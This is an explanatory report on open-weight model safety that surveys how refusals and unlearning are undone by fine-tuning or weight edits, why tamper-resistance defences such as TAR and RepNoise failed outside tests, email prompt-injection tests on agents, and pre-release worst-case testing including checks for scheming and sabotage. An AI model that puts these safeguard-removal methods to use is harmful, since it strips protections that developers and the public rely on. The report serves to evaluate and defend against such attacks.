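The gap grew with model size in both families. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. These scores would give effective capabilities of 0.52 and 0.81 at 95% compliance, but only 0.03 and 0.04 at 5% compliance. Someone who tested only the original models would see almost no difference between the two sizes.

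Part of this result follows from how the measure works. If nearly every modified model complies, the gap mostly reflects accuracy, which is higher in larger models because they know more. The result still matters because that knowledge is what an attacker gains. The measure probably understates the growth with model size, because random guessing scores 25% on WMDP, which inflates small models' results more than large ones'.

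The absolute values are less reliable. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless multiple-choice ones, in which case the product they calculate overstates the danger. They also studied only two model families, both now old, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

### Losing refusals by accident

A company that fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose can weaken its refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* A likely reason is that ordinary training data consists of requests followed by helpful answers. Each training step makes helping a little more probable, and nothing in the data rewards refusing.

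Dombrowski and colleagues included this case in their toolkit, with sets of 50 and 1,000 training examples in which every response is safe. They point out that if the company publishes its fine-tuned model or offers it through an API, malicious users can exploit a weakness the company doesn't know about.

In the Llama tests, fine-tuning also made answers to harmless trivia questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, whether the training examples were harmful or safe. A company would probably notice its product getting worse at answering customers, but it is less likely to notice missing refusals, because few customers ask about dangerous topics such as nerve agents.

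Later tests extend the finding to other safeguards that developers add after pretraining, such as circuit breaking and REX, but not to data filtering.

Refusal scores on the original model card therefore may not apply to a fine-tuned version. Thinking Machines Lab tells companies that build on Inkling to evaluate its safety for their own use before deployment. If the refusals have weakened, a company can retrain the model to refuse. Scale AI's $186 run covered only one kind of request, but it suggests that the computing need not cost much.

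### Removing refusals on purpose

Deliberately removing refusals also takes little effort. Dombrowski and colleagues did it with relatively little computation at every model size, and their fine-tuning used only 51 examples. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance withstood far more fine-tuning. Removing refusals takes less because the model already contains the information about weapons, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it.

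Removing refusals need not make the model noticeably worse either. Editing the weights directly left the quality of the Llama models' harmless answers almost unchanged. Some developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, and the TamperBench benchmark tests how well models resist such changes. Many people who want a model without refusals can download a copy that someone else has already modified.

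In July 2026, CAISI concluded that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks. It had tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The safety index from Artificial Analysis has a similar limit. To simulate a motivated actor, the company runs open models locally without safety classifiers, but such an actor could also remove the refusals.

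### What refusals are still good for

Refusals remain useful when the user can't or doesn't want to change the model's weights. Some users ask for something harmful on impulse, in distress, or without realising it is dangerous, and a refusal may be enough to stop them.

Many people also use open models through a website or app run by someone else. They can prompt the model but can't retrain it, so its refusals work much as they would in a closed model. The host can also add a guard model and ban abusive users. Thinking Machines Lab recommends this kind of layering because Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that users present as role-play or phrase indirectly.

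An organisation may also want the model to refuse some requests from its own staff. Scale AI gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who uses an open model on a network cut off from the internet. The analyst might ask for a summary of public reports on an accident at a chemical plant, then ask how to cause one as a "training exercise". No outside provider filters the second request, so unless the agency has installed its own filter, the model has to tell the two requests apart.

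Similar training protects users from third parties. An AI agent that reads email may come across a message with hidden instructions, for example to forward private files to a stranger. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. An automated system that tailored attacks to the model had more success, though GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models and fewer than the closed American ones. The attacker has no access to the agent's copy of the weights, and whoever runs the agent wants the safeguard to work.

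Refusing too much carries an extra risk for open models. A biology teacher who keeps getting refusals from a closed model can complain or switch to a competitor. With an open model, the teacher can also download a modified copy that refuses nothing, and would then lose the useful refusals along with the annoying ones.

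## Can a trained model be made to forget, or to resist retraining?

Developers can train a finished model to answer as if it had forgotten a subject, but the knowledge usually stays in the weights, and a little further training brings it back. They can also train a model to resist further training. This helps against weak attempts, but in outside tests no such method has withstood a determined attacker without badly damaging the model.

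Both approaches can be applied to a model after pretraining. This makes them attractive to a developer who discovers a dangerous ability late, because filtering the data would then require repeating the whole training run.

### How unlearning works

The best-known method of unlearning hazardous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published an early version of it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. To avoid publishing real weapons knowledge, they wrote questions about expertise that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. A model that loses this expertise should also lose much of the hazardous knowledge.

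RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the hazardous subject, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible. The retain set covers what the model should keep, such as general biology. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, training pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random target and holds its activations on the retain set close to their original values. The loss has one term for each:

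L = E_forget[ ‖h(x) − c·u‖² ] + α × E_retain[ ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖² ]

- h(x) is the list of activations that the model in training computes for text x at a chosen layer.
- u is a list of random numbers, scaled to length 1, which the developer picks once before training. c is a positive number that sets how far the activations have to move.
- h_ref(x) is the same list of activations in a frozen copy of the original model.
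- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists, and E is the average over a set of texts.
- α sets how much the second term counts.

The layers after the chosen one compute the answer from these activations. When the text is about virology, those layers receive roughly the same meaningless numbers whatever the question was, so the model answers badly. On ordinary text, their input is almost unchanged. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant that adjusts the target's length to the size of the original activations instead of using a fixed c.

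Developers usually judge the result by two scores. Accuracy on WMDP should fall towards the 25% expected from random guessing, and accuracy on a general test such as MMLU should hardly change. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

A stricter standard is that nobody could tell the unlearned model from one trained without the hazardous data. Data filtering produces the latter directly. Unlearning tries to achieve the same result without retraining from scratch, and a low test score is not enough to show that it succeeded.

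### Why the knowledge comes back

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, whose customers cannot edit the weights. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when someone can edit them. They counted unlearning as a failure if they could recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or by fine-tuning on data with little or no connection to the hazardous subject. Neither method could teach the model virology, so any virology knowledge that reappeared must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

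Łucki and colleagues compared RMU with a second unlearning method, NPO, and with ordinary refusal training using DPO. They scored answers the same way as Dombrowski and colleagues, so refusals do not affect the results. The scores below are all for Zephyr-7B.

| Safeguard | MMLU | Hazardous biology, as trained | After fine-tuning on five hazardous examples | After editing activations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
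| None | 58.1% | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 57.1% | 29.9% | 62.4% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 52.1% | 29.5% | 47.4% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 49.7% | 27.9% | 57.3% | 50.7% |

RMU did the least damage to general ability but was also the easiest to undo. Ten examples from the retain set, which contains none of the hazardous material, brought its score back to 61.6%. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. NPO was somewhat harder to undo, but it did more damage to general ability.

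RMU did pass one of the tests, in which Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the model's intermediate layers and did little better than chance. This agrees with the earlier tests that had made RMU look robust, and it fits the loss function, which trains the model to scramble those activations. But the loss function doesn't remove the weights that store the facts. The model learns to recognise hazardous text and add noise to its own processing, and once something stops the noise, the rest of the model works as before.

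In this respect, unlearning is more like refusal training than data filtering. Unlearning and refusal training both add a new behaviour but leave the underlying knowledge in the model. By contrast, the filtered models in Deep Ignorance did not improve on the filtered topics after training on harmless text.

Real erasure would have limits as well. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model can reconstruct a removed capability from related knowledge it still has. Removing that knowledge too would make the model lose legitimate abilities, as REX did, and developers find it hard to predict which ones.

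### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), a method that tries to make a safeguard survive fine-tuning by training the model against fine-tuning attacks. Newer methods have followed, but researchers still use TAR as a baseline.

TAR begins with a model that has been through an unlearning step much like RMU. Training then alternates between two loops. The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on hazardous text for 64 steps, a step being one update of the weights based on a small batch of examples. The outer loop plays the defender. It checks how much the attack achieved, then changes the original model so that a similar attack would achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times, looking for weights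 θ that minimise:

λ_TR × E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E_attack is the average over several kinds of attack.
- L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model is still bad at the hazardous subject.
- L_retain, the retain loss, is low when the model that nobody has attacked still handles ordinary text well. It adds the usual loss for predicting the next token to the squared distance between the model's activations and those it started with, as in RMU's second term.
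- λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance between resistance and usefulness. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1.

The first term distinguishes TAR from unlearning methods such as RMU because it evaluates the model after a simulated attack, while RMU's loss evaluates only the model the developer will publish.

Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when they designed L_TR to maximise the attacked model's entropy than with the more obvious choice of maximising the attacker's loss. With that choice, the attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few steps and then fell again, so an attacker who kept training would still have succeeded. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If there were only four possible tokens, a model that gave each of them 25% would have an entropy of 1.39, and one that gave a single token 97%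 and the others 1% each would have an entropy of 0.17. The defender wants the attacked model to behave like the first one on hazardous text, only guessing at the next token.

Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the outcome of 64 steps of training takes a great deal of computation, so TAR uses an approximation. It treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights, computes the adjustment that would make the attacked copy worse at the hazardous subject, and applies that adjustment to the original.

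The table gives the average results for biology across 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them 500 steps long. "Other subjects" means the parts of MMLU not closely related to the hazardous subject.

| Safeguard | Other subjects | Hazardous biology before attacks | Hazardous biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
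| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar, with scores below 29% after the attacks. However, TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three fields. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge suppressed. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

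TAR grew out of an idea called self-destructing models, which Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2023. They trained a small language model of an older type to be harder to adapt to a chosen harmful task, so that misusing it would take more effort. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) applies the same idea to newer models. If harmful fine-tuning breaks the model, the attacker gains nothing, but a vaccine researcher who fine-tunes it on virology might break it too. The defense also works only if the attacker fine-tunes the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with much less effort.

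### Why the early claims shrank

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Between the two versions, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR along with a defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise at every layer. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

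Qi and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, kept to the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to withstand. They used the developers' own published models and, at first, the developers' own code. Small changes were enough to reverse the results:

- *Repeating the attack.* The RepNoise tests had presented the training examples in the same order every time. With the order shuffled, the most successful of five runs at two of the settings made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. For TAR, the original paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third got the biology score to about 45%. The best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three.
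- *Using different software.* The same attacks were more successful and more consistent when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training program in place of the one each team had written for itself.
- *Asking the question differently.* An early TAR model scored about 25% on hazardous biology in the standard test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the format of an ordinary chat and read the full answers, it scored above 45%.

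They also found why TAR had seemed to work. The first few steps of an attack made training unstable, which damaged the model. When they trained it more steadily, most of the resistance disappeared. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss specifically to avoid this kind of defence, which acts only in the first few steps.

Neither RepNoise nor TAR fully removed what it was meant to remove. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on a hundred harmless examples was enough to restore much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its own retain set, the material it was meant to keep, restored most of its score on hazardous biology.

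The side effects were larger than the original tests had shown. TAR's developers had meanwhile released a second version, after discovering that the first version's retain set mistakenly included biology texts. The new model no longer revealed supposedly forgotten knowledge when prompted in the chat format, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. It also complied with other kinds of harmful requests more often than the unprotected model did, probably because the new training had partly undone its earlier training to refuse them.

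Qi and colleagues also objected that the first TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks. For biology, 20 of these used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings, and the two that used a very common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute broke through the safeguard. Two failures barely change an average of 28, even though an attacker needs only one success.

These problems are typical. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field and concluded that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning when outsiders test them, while ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

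Part of that gap comes from the different units. Each step uses a batch of examples, so at 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples amount to only about 310 steps. A claim of 10,000 examples and a limit of several hundred steps could therefore describe much the same resistance. The different units can't explain TAR's original claim of 5,000 steps or the RepNoise result, which changed when Qi and colleagues simply shuffled the data.

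### TamperBench

Those re-tests covered two defences. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) ran its own single set of tests on many more models. The 21 open-weight language models had up to eight billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

Hossain and colleagues tampered with each model in nine ways. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, to imitate a company that weakens its model by accident. Six were fine-tuning on harmful data in various forms, and one disturbed the model's internal activations while it ran. Qi and colleagues had shown that results depend heavily on the settings, so Hossain and colleagues used a program to try 40 combinations of settings for each model and each kind of tampering, and kept the most harmful result.

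They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a test that sends the model harmful requests and has another model grade the replies. The grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is, with lower scores being better in this version. A score near 1 means the model complies and gives answers that look useful, although the grader doesn't check whether they would work.

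Some attacks make a model comply with every request but leave it too damaged to give useful answers. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 50% had to stay at 45% or above.

Within that limit, every one of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller set of tests, larger size gave no protection. Under the same kind of attack, with only 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its eight-billion-weight counterpart scored 0.83.

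The added defences mostly made little difference. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case score of 0.88. CRL, a defence that trains the model to keep its internal activations for harmful and harmless requests apart, lowered this only to 0.87. It helped more against accidents, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR had the lowest worst-case score, at about 0.76, but the TAR model was already much weaker before any attack, scoring about 18% on MMLU-Pro instead of 45%. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from not following the requested answer format.

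Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three different models, which partly addresses the concern that the five defended models may have been poor examples of their methods. Four of the seven, including one based on self-destruction, left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability and still allowed averages of 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

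The defences looked better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. A defence called Booster, which the team had tuned for this case, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a base Llama model's score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Protection at this level could still be useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on customer data containing a few bad examples, though it would not stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

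TamperBench tested refusals rather than missing knowledge, so its results don't apply to models trained on filtered data. Its score also differs from the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured, which includes the model's knowledge of weapons.

### Gradient sealing

Unlearning and TAR both start from the model's answers, before or after an attack. A newer method targets the gradients that an attacker's training would use to adjust the weights. Li, Wang and colleagues, a separate team from the one behind WMDP, published it in September 2026 in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They show mathematically that two models can give identical answers and still differ in how fast they would learn a forbidden subject, because one has larger gradients in the directions relevant to that subject. A low score at release is therefore weak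 evidence of how easily an attacker could raise it.

The method uses the model's gates, which are small units in each layer that take in a number u and output u × σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid function also used in the DPO loss. The gradient that flows back through a gate is proportional to the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but about −0.002 at u = −8, which is more than 200 times smaller in magnitude, so training can barely change the weights that feed the gate.

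The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on text about the forbidden subject and notes which gates have their inputs rise the most. These are the gates that an attacker's training would probably use too. The developer then throws the copy away, goes back to the original model and trains it with three terms:

L = L_sup + λ_s × L_seal + λ_r × L_ret

L_sup suppresses answers on the forbidden subject, as in ordinary unlearning, and L_ret preserves performance on everything else. The new term, L_seal, penalises each selected gate when its input exceeds a chosen negative threshold, and the penalty is the square of the excess. Minimising L_seal pushes the gates into the flat part of the curve whenever the text is about the forbidden subject. Penalising the inputs takes much less computation than penalising the gradients themselves.

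The team that developed gradient sealing ran all the reported tests of it. After 125 steps of an attack, Zephyr-7B scored 65.4% on hazardous biology without a defence and 34.1% with gradient sealing. RMU, another defence in the same comparison, did almost as well at 34.8%, although Łucki and colleagues had brought an RMU version of the same model back above 60% with ten unrelated examples. The two teams used different copies of the RMU model, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that the attack in the newer study was mild. Since RMU also looked durable under that attack, the test can't show that gradient sealing is durable.

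Li and colleagues also tested whether sealing could stop a model from learning private facts about people who were absent from its earlier training data. They measured how much of the forbidden answers an attacked model could reproduce while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. Sealing reduced this figure from 50.1% to 27.9% on a Llama model with one billion weights, but only from 98.5% to 98.4% on Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model they tested. Sealing slowed the Qwen model's learning considerably when the attacker used exactly the same data as the defender, but a developer can't control which data an attacker uses.

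The seal was also partial, as the average slope at the selected gates fell by only about 24% on the forbidden subject. But the method left models able to learn new things. After fine-tuning on economics, three sealed models predicted economics text practically as well as unsealed ones. This matters to open-weight developers because many people download a model to adapt it.

### Problems that remain open

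Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for open-weight safety, three of which concern training methods. The first of these three is how to make unlearning resist tampering. They suggest running such methods for much longer or during pretraining, training against a wider variety of attacks than TAR and its successors did, and studying models that never learned a subject to see what a real lack of knowledge looks like inside a network. They also say that training after pretraining may have fundamental limits, and the results so far make that quite plausible.

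The second problem is how to give a model specific false beliefs about a hazardous procedure, so that it gives attackers wrong information. Existing techniques don't generalise reliably, and a planted falsehood can affect the model's other beliefs. The third is how to safeguard models that can look things up. Human experts are better than novices at searching the web for technical answers, and language models with more expertise may also search better, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. They also know of no tamper-resistant safeguard against such searches.

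Researchers lack a common framework for testing safeguards. They have focused on fine-tuning and neglected other changes that can weaken safeguards, such as compressing a model or merging it with another. They also don't know which of the many possible attacks a tester can safely skip, or how to test the thousands of modified models already in circulation.

Three of the other nine are about training data, including whether a model can work out dangerous abilities from harmless text. Three are about partial release, such as keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server, and three are about tracing models once they have spread.

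It is also unclear how resistance changes as models grow. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the whole strategy depends on the answer. The compute needed for an attack is the number of training steps multiplied by the compute per step. Larger models need more compute per step, but they might need fewer steps. For data filtering, there is some evidence on this from protein models and small language models. For defences that developers add after pretraining, the result for the 70-billion-weight Llama in TamperBench is discouraging, although it is only one model.

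### What a credible claim has to show

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims about AI safeguards by stating which kinds of tampering a defence covers, for how long, and what falls outside the claim. Laboratories certify some safes in a similarly specific way, as able to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The public learns almost nothing from the term "tamper-resistant" on its own, because there are so many ways to change a model.

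Within those limits, the worst result matters most. The developer should repeat every attack several times, vary its settings, and report the most successful run as well as the average. The attacks should also be designed for this particular defence by someone who understands how it works, since that is how Qi and colleagues found TAR's weakness. Outsiders have more reason to look hard for such an attack than the people who built the defence. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which would reveal a defence that holds for 200 steps and then collapses.

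A developer who says that a model has forgotten something should test whether fine-tuning it on unrelated material brings the knowledge back. This test takes little compute, and RMU, RepNoise and TAR all failed it. The developer should also ask the same questions in several formats and try to recover the knowledge without changing the weights.

A claim that a defence works must also report how much the defence harms the model's other abilities. Tests of general ability should be broad enough to catch a model that can no longer do school mathematics, and should include harmless questions close to the forbidden subject. Evaluators should run the same tests on the model after an attack, because an attack that leaves the model useless shouldn't count against the defence.

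Finally, the developer should convert the number of training steps into money, time and data. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that multiplied an attacker's work by ten could be a scientific advance and still leave the attack costing only hundreds of dollars.

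## How do developers test what a modified model could do?

Developers can estimate what an attacker might do with an open-weight model by attacking it themselves before release. They remove the model's refusals, sometimes train it to be better at a dangerous task, and measure what it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines with Inkling, and both concluded that the modified models would add little to what people could already download. American and British government testers have examined stronger open models, but only the unmodified versions.

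### Lower and upper bounds

If a developer asks its model a hundred questions about making a biological weapon and the model refuses them all, it scores zero. But someone who removes the refusals may get useful answers from the same weights. The released model's score is therefore a lower bound on the risk, and the worst case may be much higher.

The worst case for an attacker with a given budget can be written as a maximum:

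W(B) = max S(a(θ)), over every a in A(B)

- θ stands for the published weights.
- a is one way of changing the model or the tools around it, and a(θ) is the resulting system.
- S is the score on a test of dangerous ability.
- A(B) is everything an attacker could do with budget B, which covers money, data and skill. It includes leaving the model alone.

Testing the released version measures only S(θ). Worst-case testing tries several changes to the model and keeps the highest score. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on the worst case, but the highest score a tester finds is strictly a lower bound, because someone else may know a better attack. It works as an upper bound only if the tester has at least as much skill, data and money as the attackers in question, so readers of such a test need to know what kind of attacker it simulated.

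Tse and colleagues want developers to consider a whole range of possible modified versions, but the two published company studies relied mainly on fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* alongside its two gpt-oss models. The paper estimates how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts.

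OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attack, OpenAI used its own best reinforcement learning methods and the same system it uses to train its commercial reasoning models. Few real attackers have comparable methods or systems, so in that respect the test was harsher than most attacks would be.

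OpenAI first trained a version of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed intact. The company then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It didn't do this for self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it considered the model far from dangerous in that area and did not expect a little more training to change that.

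For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while working on a problem. It compared the modified model with a version of its closed model o3 trained not to refuse, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measures | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in publications | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
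| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an unpublished protocol failed | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

Testing only the released version of a model can greatly understate what a modified version could do. On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Part of the overall improvement in biology came from removing refusals and part from greater ability. The modified version still did worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that skill.

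SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. OpenAI had the model practise capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any cyber test. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

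The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and the model had already been trained extensively in that kind of work. OpenAI tried other ways to improve the score, but none added more than four percentage points.

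An attacker can also try repeatedly. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded group privately searching public code for flaws, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

#### How the results informed the release

Under OpenAI's internal policy, a model reaches "High" risk in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 below this level, and the modified gpt-oss generally scored below o3. On most biology tests, at least one other open model scored close to the released gpt-oss, which was tested without browsing. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available. This finding contributed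 to its decision to release the model. The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026 concludes that the net new harm is "limited".

The comparison with other open models is fairly convincing. OpenAI gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to its rivals, which would probably have scored higher with the same training. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

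The evidence that gpt-oss was below the "High" level is weaker. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and the modified model scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its training dataset was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and that it used simple tools. It also did not try further pretraining on the documents it had filtered out, though it thought an attacker might not gain much quickly that way because the filter had made little difference.

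All the models in the comparison are now far behind the frontier. In December 2026, AISI judged an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. A new model that did no better than o3 would still pose little added risk, but few leading open models would now do that poorly. OpenAI warned in 2025 that even small open models could reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

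### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines tested its models Inkling, released on July 15, 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small, released on July 30. Neither was among the world's most capable models, so the company mainly wanted to know whether they would add risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input could make a harmful ability easier to use.

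The internal tests covered dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. They also covered ordinary misuse and harmful prompts in 17 languages, with text, images and audio. The company reports that both models performed similarly to other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on general misuse.
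- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons).
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Thinking Machines reported finding no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. Where it tested safeguards, it did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

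The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its CBRN and cyber tests on them. These versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This test was narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking. The results therefore apply more to someone who only removes a model's refusals than to a skilled team that also improves its abilities.

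They are also hard to check. The post, the Inkling model card and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) contain no scores from the CBRN and cyber tests for either the original or the modified models. The outside testers' findings appear only in the company's summary. Readers cannot tell how close the modified versions came to the strongest open models, or whether FAR.AI tested a version without refusals.

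The conclusion is still plausible, because stronger open models were already available. On the Thinking Machines Lab model card, Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, a test of using a computer through text commands, and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for a month by then. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Inkling scored 29.7% without tools and GLM-5.2 scored 40.1%. These general scores can't replace tests of weapons-related capabilities, but they make it less likely that Inkling was unusually dangerous.

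### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were each probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks at release, so tests of them are more informative about the risks from leading open models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights.

ExploitBench, one of its cyber tests, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive consists of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

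| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Public | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public | No score | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI tested the closed models with their external filters turned off, so the scores reflect what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

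CAISI's biology questions measured how readily GLM-5.2 would answer, not whether its answers were correct. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. These scores suggest that GLM-5.2 has broad scientific knowledge close to the best closed models, but the test does not measure the practical skills needed to build a weapon.

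CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot made the model available online on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The agencies released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. Moonshot published the weights afterwards, as TechInformed confirms.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in this assessment. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

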